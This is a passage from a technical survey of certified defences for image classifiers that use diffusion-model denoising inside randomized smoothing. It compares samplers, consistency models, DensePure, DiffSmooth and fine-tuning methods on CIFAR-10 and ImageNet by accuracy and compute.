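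The ODE does better than the random process because it leaves out the extra noise, which has nothing to do with the picture. A defender could also make the random process deterministic by using the same seed for every copy, but the average share of correct labels over all possible seeds would still be 78%.

But the ODE is sometimes less accurate than a vote. Suppose that +1 is four times as common as −1. At x = −0.6, the original is slightly more likely to be +1 (55%), and a large vote would return +1, but the ODE ends at −1. The ODE has to reproduce the proportions of the clean images, so it sends 20% of all noisy values to −1, while the most accurate rule would send only 16%. The loss of accuracy is small in this case, with 88.3% of noisy values correct instead of 88.8%. Li and colleagues point out that the ODE in their example returns the clean image closest to the noisy one, but this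 depends on the two images being equally common.

### The EDM sampler against one step

Carlini and colleagues tested a deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10 in the paper that introduced one-step diffusion denoising. They used EDM, published by Karras and colleagues in 2022, and set its highest noise level to match the smoothing noise. At each step, the sampler computes a direction, makes a trial move along it, computes the direction again at the end point, and then moves from the starting point along the average of the two. Each step takes two network evaluations except the last, which takes one, so eighteen steps take 35 evaluations.

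The table shows the percentage of denoised images that two classifiers labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

At σ = 1.0, switching from one-step images to the EDM sampler gained the Wide-ResNet 18 points and the ViT only 3.2, which almost eliminated the ViT's 15-point lead. We would expect this from the two-point example if blur affects the ViT less. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the ViT is more robust to the changes that noising and denoising introduce.

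These figures are accuracies averaged over noisy copies of the images, not certified accuracies, and the same average is compatible with very different certificates. If 54% of the images are classified correctly on every copy and the rest on none, the average is 54% and nearly all of the correctly classified images would have large radii. The average is also 54% if every image is classified correctly on 54% of its copies, but then no radius at σ = 1.0 would exceed about 0.1.

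The EDM sampler requires 35 times as much computation as one step. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on an A6000, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with it at N = 100,000 would take about 53 minutes, far less than DensePure's 10 hours.

### DDIM and the speed of purification

Denoising diffusion implicit models, or DDIM, are an older route to deterministic sampling. Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, used DDIM to study how speed and randomness affect a diffusion defence. A DDIM step is

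x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − s²) · ε̂ + s · (fresh noise), with s = η√β̃

The setting η controls the randomness. At η = 1 the update is the ordinary random step with the smaller noise variance β̃. At η = 0 the sampler adds no fresh noise and instead puts back the noise the network has just predicted, at a lower strength. Dividing both sides by √ᾱ_{t−1} shows that this deterministic update is a straight-line (Euler) step along the probability-flow ODE.

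The tables below give Wu and colleagues' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different amounts of randomness and different numbers of steps.

| η | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 10.03 | 11.23 | 86.34 | 90.68 | 91.41 |

| Reverse steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over 1,000 steps | 40 times | 20 times | 10 times | 5 times |
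| Accuracy under attack | 9.17 | 91.41 | 91.65 | 91.89 |

These figures measure accuracy against one attack, so none is certified. They suggest that cutting the number of steps from 200 to 50 barely lowers accuracy, while cutting it to 25 makes the defence ineffective.

In the first table, the deterministic sampler's accuracy is 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Wu and colleagues conclude that less randomness makes the defence more fragile under attack, but their algorithm suggests a different cause. It starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide, by shifting each step towards a noisy version of that picture. The shift is proportional to the variance of the fresh noise, so if their DDIM runs followed the same formula, the guidance disappeared at η = 0 and the sampler generated images unrelated to the input. A defence that starts from a noisy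 copy of the input, as in randomized smoothing, doesn't have this problem.

The paper's only certified results come from a separate experiment with an unguided random sampler, N = 1,000 and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. This experiment didn't compare samplers or step counts. Certified accuracy was 44% at radius 0.5 and 24% at 1.0. The paper's best results from classifiers trained on noise were 40% and 19%. The radii may be too large, because the paper uses σ = 0.59, which is the noise on an image that the forward process has already shrunk. If the model takes pixel values from −1 to 1, as diffusion models usually do, correcting for the shrinkage and converting to the usual 0 to 1 scale gives σ of about 0.37.

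Purifying one CIFAR-10 image with 50 steps took 0.92 seconds. At that rate, certifying an image from 1,000 copies would take about 15 minutes, although large batches should be much faster.

Randomness has a different role in defences without a certificate. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez et al., 2025) adds noise to an otherwise deterministic sampler because a fixed path could help an attacker adapt. This concern doesn't apply to certified defences, because a certificate doesn't rely on secrecy.

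### Consistency models

A consistency model is a network that maps a noisy image and its noise level t directly to the clean image that the ODE would reach from there. All points on one ODE path lead to the same clean image, so the network should give the same output for all of them, hence the name.

Training doesn't require solving the whole ODE for each example. In the version that Li and colleagues use, an existing diffusion model acts as a teacher:

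1. Add noise to a training image.
2. Use the diffusion model to take one short step along the ODE, to a slightly lower noise level.
3. Train the consistency model to give the same output for both points.

At the lowest noise level, the design forces the network to return its input almost unchanged, so it can't satisfy step 3 by giving the same output for every image. Correct outputs then spread from low noise levels to high ones, because the network learns to match its output at each level to its output at the level just below.

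In the two-point example, an ideal consistency model would return +1 where one-step denoising returns 0.46. The ODE steps still require computation, but only during training, not for every noisy copy of every image.

### Consistency Purification

Li and colleagues put a consistency model in front of an ordinary classifier, a defence they call Consistency Purification. The model works with images that aren't scaled down when noise is added, so the noise levels are easy to match. For each σ, they choose the nearest level from the model's training schedule.

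The ODE guarantees only that its outputs as a whole look like clean images, so it may turn a noisy image of a dog into a realistic image of a wolf. Li and colleagues therefore measure the average distance between the original image and the purified one, which they call transport. They prove that the probability of a distance greater than r is at most the transport divided by r. This bound is Markov's inequality, which holds for any non-negative quantity, and it doesn't show whether the label stays the same.

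In their measurements, the consistency model had lower transport than one-step denoising with an older diffusion model. The posterior mean has the lowest possible squared error, but transport uses the plain distance, so another denoiser can have lower transport. In the two-point example at σ = 1, the ODE has the lower average distance (0.32 against 0.45), while the posterior mean has the lower average squared distance (0.45 against 0.63). The different diffusion models may also explain part of the measured gap.

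Li and colleagues fine-tuned the consistency model to keep the purified image closer to the original. They added noise to training images at σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 and trained the model to minimise the LPIPS difference between its output and the clean image. They also tried two pixel-by-pixel measures. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the FID at σ = 0.25, where a lower FID means more realistic images.

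| Fine-tuning | FID | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 33.2 |
| Absolute pixel error | 96.8 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 31.4 |
| Squared pixel error | 102.1 | 77.0 | 59.8 | 33.4 |
| LPIPS | 20.5 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 35.4 |

Fine-tuning on squared error pulls the model back towards the posterior mean, which explains why its images became less realistic, but its certified accuracy hardly changed. This fits with the small gain that the ViT got from the EDM sampler, since the classifier here was also a ViT.

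Making images more realistic is therefore probably not the only way LPIPS helps. It also penalises changes to the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Salman and colleagues' denoisers trained to preserve labels had a similar advantage over those trained only to reproduce pixels.

Fine-tuning on every noise level from 0 to 1 gave 59.8% certified accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 62.4% for fine-tuning on only the three test levels. Carlini and colleagues had found that training on a wide range of noise helps a denoiser, but the consistency model had already received that training before fine-tuning.

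### Certified accuracy on small images

Li and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with N = 10,000 and the ViT classifier. The table shows certified accuracy (%) at each radius for the best of the three noise levels. DDPM is the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used, and EDM is a newer diffusion model that was the teacher for the consistency model.

| Method | Evaluations per copy | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
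|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DDPM | 1 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| One-step EDM | 1 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| Probability-flow ODE with EDM | several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model | 1 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuned consistency model | 1 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

The ODE had higher certified accuracy than one-step EDM at every radius, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. These gains are about as modest as the ViT's improvement in Carlini and colleagues' test. The consistency model stayed within 0.8 points, or four images, of the ODE at every radius, so it kept the benefit of the extra steps without the extra computation.

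The fine-tuned model averaged about five points more than one-step DDPM, which Li and colleagues present as their main result. Some of that gain comes from replacing DDPM with EDM, a better diffusion model. At ε = 0.5, this switch accounts for 3.2 of the 6.8 points gained, the consistency model for 1.0 and fine-tuning for 2.6. The fine-tuned model's average lead over one-step EDM is about three points.

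The fine-tuned model also worked with other classifiers. At ε = 0.5 it reached 59.8% with a Wide-ResNet and 57.6% with a smaller ResNet.

Li and colleagues used ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The only public consistency model for this dataset required the image's class as an input, which isn't available in a defence. They therefore retrained the model for 120,000 steps to work without the class, and certified 100 images at noise levels between 0.05 and 0.25.

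| Method | ε = 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DDPM | 53 | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Consistency model | 61 | 34 | 19 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned consistency model | 69 | 35 | 21 | 16 |

Each point is one image, so the differences at ε = 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The gain of 16 images at radius zero is more convincing. No public EDM model was available for a one-step comparison, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from following the ODE.

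### The comparison with DensePure

Li and colleagues call their defence "Pareto superior", meaning that it is at least as good as its rivals on both compute and accuracy and better on one of them. They argue that it needs less compute than DensePure and is more accurate than one-step DDPM. To be Pareto superior to DensePure, it would also have to be at least as accurate, but their results table does not include DensePure.

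Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for DensePure also cover 500 images and use the same type of classifier, but with ten times as many noisy copies (N), which makes larger radii easier to certify. Both teams also tested one-step DDPM, so the gap between those results gives a rough estimate of the effect of N.

| | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure, N = 100,000 | 87.6 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
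| Fine-tuned consistency model, N = 10,000 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| DensePure's lead | −2.6 | −2.8 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| One-step DDPM, N = 100,000 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| One-step DDPM, N = 10,000 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| Gap between the one-step results | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| DensePure's lead after subtracting the gap | −3.0 | −3.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

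The difference in N accounts for about a third of DensePure's lead at ε = 0.75 and most of it at 1.0. The remaining leads at 0.5 and 1.0 are eight and three images, which is weak evidence when the two teams may have chosen different test images. The lead of 4.2 points at 0.75 is 21 images and is harder to dismiss. The adjustment for N is approximate because extra copies help most when many images are just short of the required radius, and the number of such images differs between methods.

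The consistency model was also based on a better diffusion model, EDM, whereas DensePure used DDPM. Switching to EDM improved one-step denoising alone by up to 3.2 points. DensePure might also gain from the switch, but neither paper tested this.

The consistency model is therefore better than one-step DDPM for the same compute per copy during certification. It is more accurate than DensePure at small radii and probably less accurate around 0.75, but it uses 1 evaluation per copy instead of 400. Most defenders would accept losing a few points of accuracy for that reduction in compute.

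### Newer one-step models and full-size ImageNet

Li and colleagues have no results at ImageNet's usual resolution of 256 by 256 pixels because no consistency model for that resolution was publicly available and they lacked the resources to train one.

Image generation has since moved towards flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction from noise to a clean image along a straight line. Collaert and colleagues use it in FlowPure. At time t, the noisy image is t times the clean image plus 1 − t times pure noise. Dividing by t gives the clean image at full strength with noise of standard deviation (1 − t)/t. A smoothing defence could therefore start such a model at

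t = 1/(1 + σ)

with σ in the model's units. Certification would work as it does with any other denoiser. But a single straight step to the end would again give the posterior mean, so a standard flow-matching model has no built-in advantage over one-step diffusion. The advantage would have to come from a model trained to jump along the whole path, such as a consistency model or MeanFlow, a 2025 method that predicts the average direction over the path.

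Defences that use flow matching or MeanFlow seem to have no published certificates. Collaert and colleagues tested FlowPure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only against attacks. The version that starts from noisy images uses t = 0.85 by default (σ of about 0.18), which is below the smallest noise level in most certification studies. *DBLP* (2025) trained a one-step purifier with a form of consistency distillation and tested it on ImageNet, also by measuring accuracy under attack.

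Lei and colleagues report the closest certified result on full-size ImageNet, using a single network that labels noisy images directly. They apply the consistency idea to the network's internal features rather than to images. In pre-training, they add the same noise pattern to an image at two neighbouring strengths and train the network to give both versions similar features. The two versions lie approximately on the same ODE path. The training also pushes apart the features of different images. They then fine-tune the network with class labels, separately for each σ.

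They compared this network with one-step denoising and DensePure on 500 images, using N = 10,000. Both diffusion defences used a ViT classifier with as many parameters as this network. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| DensePure, one vote | 76.6 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 22.2 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
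| DensePure, five votes | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
| Lei and colleagues' network | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |

Their network was about as accurate as one-step denoising at radius zero and 3.8 to 5.8 points more accurate from ε = 1.0 upwards. It was also far faster. DensePure with five votes was more accurate at ε = 0.5, but it was the slowest of the four methods.

These results don't show how a consistency model would perform as a denoiser on full-size ImageNet. Lei and colleagues' network doesn't produce a clean image, so it can't go in front of an existing classifier, and it needs separate fine-tuning for each noise level.

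## Spending computation outside the reverse process

Classifying an image with a ResNet-50 takes far less time than denoising it, so a few extra classifier passes per noisy copy add little time. Extra training is another option, because the defender does it once rather than for every image. DiffSmooth, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, does both. It denoises each noisy copy once, then classifies the result many times with a classifier trained on noisy images.

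### How DiffSmooth works

DiffSmooth labels each of the N noisy copies as follows:

1. Denoise the copy in one step.
2. Make m duplicates of the denoised image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation σ′ no larger than σ.
3. Run a classifier trained on noisy images on all m duplicates and average its class probabilities.
4. Give the copy the label with the highest average.

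The N labels are then counted as usual. Steps 1 to 4 together form a random base classifier, so the certified radius is still σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound on p_A, and σ′ doesn't appear in it. A certificate needs N network evaluations and N × m classifier passes.

A classifier trained on noisy images does badly on denoised ones, so it helps to add noise back after denoising. When Zhang and colleagues tested noise-trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with one-step denoising, the best certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 was 29.6% without added noise and 48.2% with it. Adding noise without denoising first is worse still. At σ = 0.5, a second round of noise with σ′ = 0.5 cut certified accuracy at radius zero from 56.8% to 2.2%.

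DensePure's K votes choose between different clean images, whereas DiffSmooth's m classifications all use duplicates of the same denoised image, so averaging them can't recover the correct label if the denoiser has turned a dog into a wolf. Averaging can still stop blur and small denoising errors from changing the label.

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that bounds how far from the original picture the random reverse process is likely to end. The bound is too loose to explain the results. It is at least the size of the noise on the input plus σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Smoothing noise has a size of about σ√d, so a noisy copy would meet the bound without any denoising.

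### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, with N = 10,000 and m = 21 for DiffSmooth. "Adversarial" means that the classifier was also trained on adversarial examples.

| Classifier | Method | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noise-trained, no denoiser | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | One-step denoising | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
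| ResNet-50 | DiffSmooth, noise-trained | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffSmooth, adversarial | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| BEiT | Noise-trained, no denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT | One-step denoising | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT | DiffSmooth, noise-trained | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

With the noise-trained ResNet-50, DiffSmooth gained 7 to 11 points over the same kind of classifier without a denoiser. Its lead over one-step denoising with BEiT is less certain. That row repeats the original 2022 figures, which give DiffSmooth a lead of 6 to 15 points across the five radii, but Xiao and colleagues got higher figures when they reran the method, which reduces the lead to about 3 to 7 points.

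The five figures in the last row also come from five different combinations of σ and σ′. The amount of added noise that works best increases with the radius. At σ = 1.0, BEiT's certified accuracy with σ′ = 0.12 was 62.2% at radius zero and 18.6% at ε = 3.0, compared with 50.8% and 24.8% with σ′ = 1.0. Each σ′ has its own classifier, and each BEiT classifier was fine-tuned on noisy images for 30 epochs.

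The added noise was stronger than the training noise by 0.01 to 0.03, to compensate for the blur in denoised images. On ImageNet, this raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 46.0% to 48.2% at ε = 1.0.

### How many classifications per copy

Zhang and colleagues tried m = 1, 3, 5, 11 and 21. Certified accuracy rose with each increase, and they consider m = 5 good enough in practice.

A large m adds little time with a ResNet-50 but much more with BEiT. By the earlier estimate for an A100, BEiT takes about 270 seconds to classify 10,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels. DiffSmooth's version uses images of 224 by 224, which should take about 52 seconds if time is proportional to the number of pixels. With m = 21, classification would then take about 18 minutes, compared with a little over three minutes for denoising.

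In another test, Zhang and colleagues fixed the total number of classifier passes at about 10,000, the number used for a one-step certificate, and reduced N as m rose. The table shows the results with BEiT.

| Method | N | m | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 10,000 | 1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DiffSmooth | 2,000 | 5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
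| DiffSmooth | 1,000 | 10 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 |
| DiffSmooth | 500 | 20 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 31.9 |

The paper describes these settings as equal in computation, but DiffSmooth needs much less. With N = 2,000 it uses a fifth of the diffusion evaluations of the one-step defence, and with N = 500 it uses a twentieth. It still has higher certified accuracy at every radius in the table.

The smaller N reduces certified accuracy most at ε = 1.5, where the full method reached 53.0%. With 2,000 copies, σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above about 1.35 even if every copy agrees, so the defender has to use σ = 1.0, which is less accurate. The test didn't include one-step denoising with N = 2,000, so it doesn't show how much accuracy that method would lose for the same saving.

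### DiffSmooth and DensePure

Both methods have ImageNet results from 500 images with N = 10,000. DensePure's figures are for forty votes of ten steps.

| Method | Network evaluations | Classifier passes | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSmooth | 10,000 | 210,000 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| DensePure | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

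DensePure leads at every radius, but by only three images at 0.5 and five at 3.0. Its leads of 19 images at 1.0 and 23 at 2.0 are harder to attribute to chance. DiffSmooth achieves roughly half of DensePure's gain over the one-step rerun at 1.0 and 2.0, and about 80% or more at the other radii. It uses one network evaluation for every 400 in DensePure.

DiffSmooth fine-tunes BEiT on noisy images, while DensePure uses a published classifier unchanged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling method. Someone who can't retrain the classifier can't use DiffSmooth in this form.

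On CIFAR-10, DiffSmooth had higher certified accuracy than DensePure at most radii, even though it used a small ResNet-110 and DensePure used a ViT. Its best version reached 76.2% at ε = 0.25, 65.6% at 0.5, 57.0% at 0.75 and 43.6% at 1.0, which is 0.4 points below DensePure at 0.25 but 1.0, 6.6 and 6.2 points above it at the larger radii. The ResNet-110 had been trained with noise, adversarial examples and extra unlabelled images, and it reached 52.6% at 0.75 and 39.4% at 1.0 without a denoiser. Most of the advantage at large radii therefore comes from how the classifier was trained.

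### Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

Another way to handle blur is to train the classifier on it. The defender adds noise to each training image, denoises it in one step and fine-tunes the classifier on the result, keeping the original label. Certification then works as it does in the one-step defence and takes the same amount of computation.

Carlini and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10. The table shows their certified accuracy with the ViT classifier.

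| Classifier | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ViT | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning put the one-step defence ahead of every earlier method in their comparison at ε = 0.5 as well as 0.25, but left it about four points behind at the two larger radii. At ε = 0.25, fine-tuning gained 2.6 points, about the same as the 2.8 points DensePure gained over its own one-step baseline. At 0.5 and 0.75, the gain from fine-tuning was less than half of DensePure's, but fine-tuning requires no extra evaluations at certification time.

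Hedayatnia and colleagues found much larger gains with a ResNet-110. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised its certified accuracy from 45.2% to 57.0% at ε = 0.5 and from 23.0% to 42.8% at ε = 1.0. Larger gains are to be expected, since weaker classifiers also gained more from DensePure and from the deterministic EDM sampler. Surprisingly, the ResNet-110 also overtook the fine-tuned ViT at ε = 1.0 (42.8% against 35.5%), with a tenth as many noisy copies. The two teams may have fine-tuned for very different lengths of time.

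### Training on the hardest noise

Random noise mostly produces denoised images of typical difficulty, while a large certified radius depends on the rare copies that the classifier gets wrong. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore look for noise that the denoiser and classifier handle badly, and train on that. For each training image, their 2025 method does the following:

1. Draw random noise with standard deviation 1, scale it to the chosen noise level and add it to the image. Denoise the result in one step and classify it.
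2. Calculate how each noise value affects the classifier's loss, by taking the gradient back through the classifier and the diffusion network.
3. Shift every noise value by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss (0.05 on ImageNet).
4. Add the shifted noise to the original image, denoise again, and train the classifier to give the result the correct label.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the attack changes the smoothing noise, not the image. The diffusion model stays fixed, and certification is the ordinary one-step procedure with random noise.

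The tables compare the published classifier with both kinds of fine-tuned classifier. The CIFAR-10 results use a ResNet-110 on 500 images, and the ImageNet results use an 87-million-parameter BEiT-v2 on 100 images. All results use N = 10,000.

| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
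| Hardest noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

| ImageNet | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Hardest noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The hardest noise adds four to six points at ε = 0.5 and above, but lowers the best result at radius zero from 79.0% to 76.4%. All four figures in the CIFAR-10 row for the hardest noise come from one classifier at σ = 0.5, so a defender could get them all at once.

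The ImageNet results show the same trend, but each percentage point represents one image. The gain from using the hardest noise instead of random noise is between one and seven images.

With a ResNet-110, no extra data and N = 100,000, DiffSmooth reached certified accuracies of 72.0%, 62.8%, 51.2% and 41.2% at the same four CIFAR-10 radii. The hardest-noise classifier matches DiffSmooth at radius 0.5 and beats it at 0.75 and 1.0, using a tenth as many noisy copies and one classifier pass per copy. If the two sets of test images are similar, training on the denoiser's output is the better use of computation for large radii.

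### What the training costs

Fine-tuning on denoised images is slower than ordinary fine-tuning because every training image has to go through the diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues considered it too much computation for ImageNet and added slightly stronger noise as a compromise.

This training takes little computation compared with DensePure. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so one epoch with random noise takes 1.2 million network evaluations, while DensePure needs 4 million to certify a single picture. The hardest-noise method evaluates the network twice per training image and also computes a gradient through it. If the gradient takes one to two times as long as an evaluation, an epoch takes as long as about 3.6 to 4.8 million evaluations, or roughly one DensePure certificate.

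Hedayatnia and colleagues don't give training times, but they say that searching for the hardest noise in more than one step makes training take much longer. They used a single step on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits, two steps raised certified accuracy at ε = 1.25 from 90.4% to 92.0%, while four steps gave 91.0%.

### Fine-tuning the denoiser instead

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, fine-tuned the diffusion model and left the classifier unchanged. They added two terms to the usual training loss. The first rewards denoised images that the classifier labels correctly. The second is meant to make the smoothed classifier less confident when it is wrong. It applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label, and trains the denoiser to change one of those labels.

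They compared this with fine-tuning the classifier, using a ViT on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned part | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.3 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 39.3 | 31.0 |
| Denoiser | 75.1 | 64.1 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |
| Classifier | 76.0 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| Both | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 |

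The two approaches gave almost the same gains, and combining them added little. One fine-tuned denoiser works for every σ, whereas the best classifier changes with σ. Jeong and Shin also recommend their method for classifiers that users can only query, but the training needs gradients through a classifier, so these users would have to train with a substitute classifier.

Fine-tuning took about a day and a half on one A100 GPU for CIFAR-10 and about four days on eight older V100s for ImageNet.

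### Several noise levels in one defence

Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing combines several noise levels in one classifier. It starts with the largest σ and accepts a label if the base classifier assigns it to more than half of the noisy copies. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

The certificate has to rule out an attack that makes the defence stop too early. Suppose it stops at level k with a share p for the winning label. At each larger noise level σ_j, let q_j be the share of the most common other label. The certified radius is the smallest of

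σ_k Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for every larger level j

For example, a defence might use only two noise levels, σ = 1.0 and σ = 0.25. Given a photograph of a dog, no class gets a majority at σ = 1.0, where 40% of the noisy copies are classified as "wolf". At σ = 0.25, 95% are classified as "dog". The second level alone would certify a radius of 0.41, but an attack of size 0.25 could raise the share for "wolf" to one half at the first level, so the certified radius is only 0.25. In practice, the procedure uses confidence bounds on these shares.

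The table shows the ImageNet results with a ViT, N = 10,000 at each level, and no fine-tuning of the denoiser. A dash means σ is too small to certify that radius.

| Noise levels | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 78.8 | 61.4 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 only | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | – |
| 1.0 only | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |

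The combination has higher certified accuracy than σ = 1.0 alone at every radius, and more than doubles it at radius zero. But its certified accuracy is 19 points lower than that of σ = 0.25 at ε = 0.5, and 12 points lower than that of σ = 0.5 at ε = 1.0. Part of the loss comes from confident mistakes at the largest noise level, because the defence stops after a confident prediction and never reaches the more accurate levels. Fine-tuning the denoiser recovered 3.5 points at radius zero and 1.6 at ε = 0.5.

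A certificate takes 10,000 network evaluations if the first noise level produces a majority and 30,000 if all three levels are needed. On CIFAR-10, certification took about 1.5 times as long on average as with a single level. The increase is probably larger on ImageNet, since far fewer images get a clear answer at σ = 1.0.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate classifier with a diffusion model that takes a class name as an extra input. The model should denoise a picture of a dog better when given "dog" than when given "wolf", so the class with the smallest denoising error becomes the label.

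For smoothing, the method has to label noisy pictures. The more accurate of its two versions first denoises a noisy copy once, without specifying a class, to get a reference image. It then adds more noise to the copy to reach each of T′ higher noise levels, and at each level it denoises the result once for every class. The score for a class is the weighted sum of squared differences between that class's outputs and the reference. Counting the labels over N noisy copies gives the usual certificate.

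Leaving out the first denoising step, a certificate therefore needs

N × T′ × (number of classes) network evaluations

On CIFAR-10 with N = 10,000, this takes 10 million evaluations for T′ = 100 and 100 million for T′ = 1,000, while DensePure takes 40 million. Chen and colleagues print totals ten times as high for both their own method and DensePure, so the ratio between them is still correct.

| CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
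|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 40 million | 87.6 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Diffusion classifier, T′ = 100 | 10 million | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| Diffusion classifier, T′ = 1,000 | 100 million | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

At ε = 0.5, the larger setting reached 70.7%, compared with 64.6% for DensePure. The method achieved this with no extra training images and a tenth as many noisy copies as DensePure. Some of the gain may come from the newer EDM diffusion model, which also improved one-step denoising by up to three points.

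The number of evaluations per noisy copy grows with the number of classes, so on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and T′ = 100, each copy would need 100,000. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues use the same noisy images for every class, so that chance differences in the noise don't favour one class. On CIFAR-10 this let them use as few as eight noise levels, or 80 evaluations per copy, without losing accuracy, although the certified results above use 100 or 1,000 levels. They also discard unlikely classes after a quick first comparison and use the remaining evaluations to compare the classes that are left. They report that these changes cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

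Even so, they tested ImageNet only at 64 by 64 pixels, with N = 1,000, because they had no class-conditional model for full-size images. Certified accuracy was 46.3% at ε = 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0. DensePure reached 35.4% and 18.6% in the same comparison, but it used a small classifier trained without extra data, so it lacked the strong pretrained classifier that helps it on full-size images.

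## Certifying with fewer noisy copies

Halving N, the number of noisy copies, halves the computation for both the diffusion model and the classifier. The base classifier does not change, so neither does p_A, but the defender can only prove a smaller lower bound on p_A.

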